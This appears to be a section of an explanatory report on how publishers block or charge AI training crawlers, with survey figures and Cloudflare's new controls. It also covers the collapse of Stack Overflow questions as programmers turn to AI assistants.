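Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025, and separately from 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table shows how many refused GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

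| Sites | Share that refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top 1,000 websites | 25.2% |
| Top 100,000 | 13.4% |
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Shopping sites in the top million | 4.0% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets with a high rating for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets with a mixed rating | 8.4% |
| Outlets with a low rating | 3.7% |

The outlets readers have most reason to trust are the most likely to ask AI crawlers to stay away. In a collection split evenly between high-rated and low-rated outlets, obeying these requests would reduce the high-rated share from 50% to 32%. The share of FineWeb's text from highly rated sources fell from 0.46% in the 2020 portion to 0.26% in the 2025 portion. Blocking may have contributed, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not separate its effect from other changes in the web over that period.

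Refusing crawlers does little about text that developers already have. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that have since disallowed Common Crawl's crawler on those pages. Refusal also affects researchers, because 9.5% of the top million sites refuse Common Crawl, the archive behind most measurements of AI text. If careful publishers leave the archive in large numbers, those studies will overstate AI's share of the web.

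### Unpaid copying and distrust

A publisher that blocks GPTBot does not want a company to copy its work without paying, and one that has lost search visits to AI summaries has one more reason to object. Blocking the crawler does not mean the publisher distrusts the web. Human readers can still see the content, since the block applies only to crawlers.

The exceptions sites make support this reading. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. A newspaper that feared contamination by AI would gain nothing by admitting one AI company and excluding the rest. Sites are also less likely to refuse crawlers that fetch a page at a user's request, which may at least bring a link or a reader. Only 6.5% of the top million sites refused the one ChatGPT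 uses.

Default settings have since led more sites to refuse AI training crawlers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, planned to block training crawlers on pages with advertising from 15 September 2026 unless the owner chose otherwise. In August, Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that ad-funded sites now refused training by default, and that Cloudflare could write an owner's choices into robots.txt on every plan, including the free one.

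The 2025 figures mostly recorded decisions that someone at the website had made. Under Cloudflare's default, an owner who never opens the settings page also counts as refusing, so a higher blocking rate in future surveys would be poor evidence that more owners object. The default may also change which pages developers lose. The sites of mostly machine-written text that He and Govindan found were often commercial, and if many of them carry advertising and use Cloudflare, the default would keep crawlers away from some of the worst text as well as some of the best.

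Until recently, a site that refused a crawler used for both search and training risked losing its place in search results. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let a site stay in search while refusing training, under an approach shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Owners have much less to lose by refusing training under this approach, so more of them may do so.

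Other tools let sites charge instead of refusing. In July, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that charges for access to any web page or dataset, with payment in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency (Lohe, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, 2026). Under a different Cloudflare scheme, which entered beta testing on 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher (*Pay Per Use*, 2026). Charging for access is easier to enforce because the site can withhold the page until someone pays, while payment by use depends on the AI companies' own reports. A small site that could never negotiate a licence with OpenAI might earn something from either scheme, but it is too early to know whether the sums are worthwhile.

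If paying for training data becomes common, only developers with money will be able to train on good recent journalism. University researchers and small companies would lose the most, because they have relied on free archives such as Common Crawl.

### Stack Overflow and the questions nobody asks in public

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer each other's questions, has lost its supply of new human text, though anyone can still read the site. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database.

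| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number had almost halved before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. But it fell by an average of about 7% a year then, compared with about 71% a year since. At the old pace, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. The real fall is probably steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and, as KIberblick notes, older questions have had more time to be deleted.

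AI is the most likely cause of the change in pace, because the questions that models answer best disappeared fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and classified a sample of those about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions in that sample fell from 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later. The fall in easier questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow already covered extensively, and so that models had probably trained on most. Reddit, which people use more for conversation, saw no comparable decline.

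Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, because the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. But the total number of questions fell so much that the number of advanced ones must have fallen too. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell about 86%, from about 16,000 a month when ChatGPT appeared to about 2,200 in late 2025, while basic questions fell 99%.

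Programmers now often take coding problems to an AI assistant. KIberblick points out that the solution then stays in one person's chat history, where nobody else can find it, correct it or add that it stopped working in a later version. In this case people have moved from the open web to a closed channel, although convenience explains the move better than distrust does. The AI company also gets a private record of what programmers ask, which its competitors can't crawl. When a new programming tool appears, models trained on old public answers may get by with its documentation and code, but nobody knows yet how well.

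Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community wrote that the site's answers still help train and improve AI models. OpenAI signed a partnership with the company in 2024. In the site's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, while developers also reported using it to check AI answers. For that purpose, a dated answer that other programmers have tested and criticised is still a useful trust signal.

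The company has turned to business customers. In September it launched a new version of Stack Internal, which collects a firm's own technical knowledge, records where each piece came from and has experts check it when necessary. The result is available to employees and their AI tools but not to the public.
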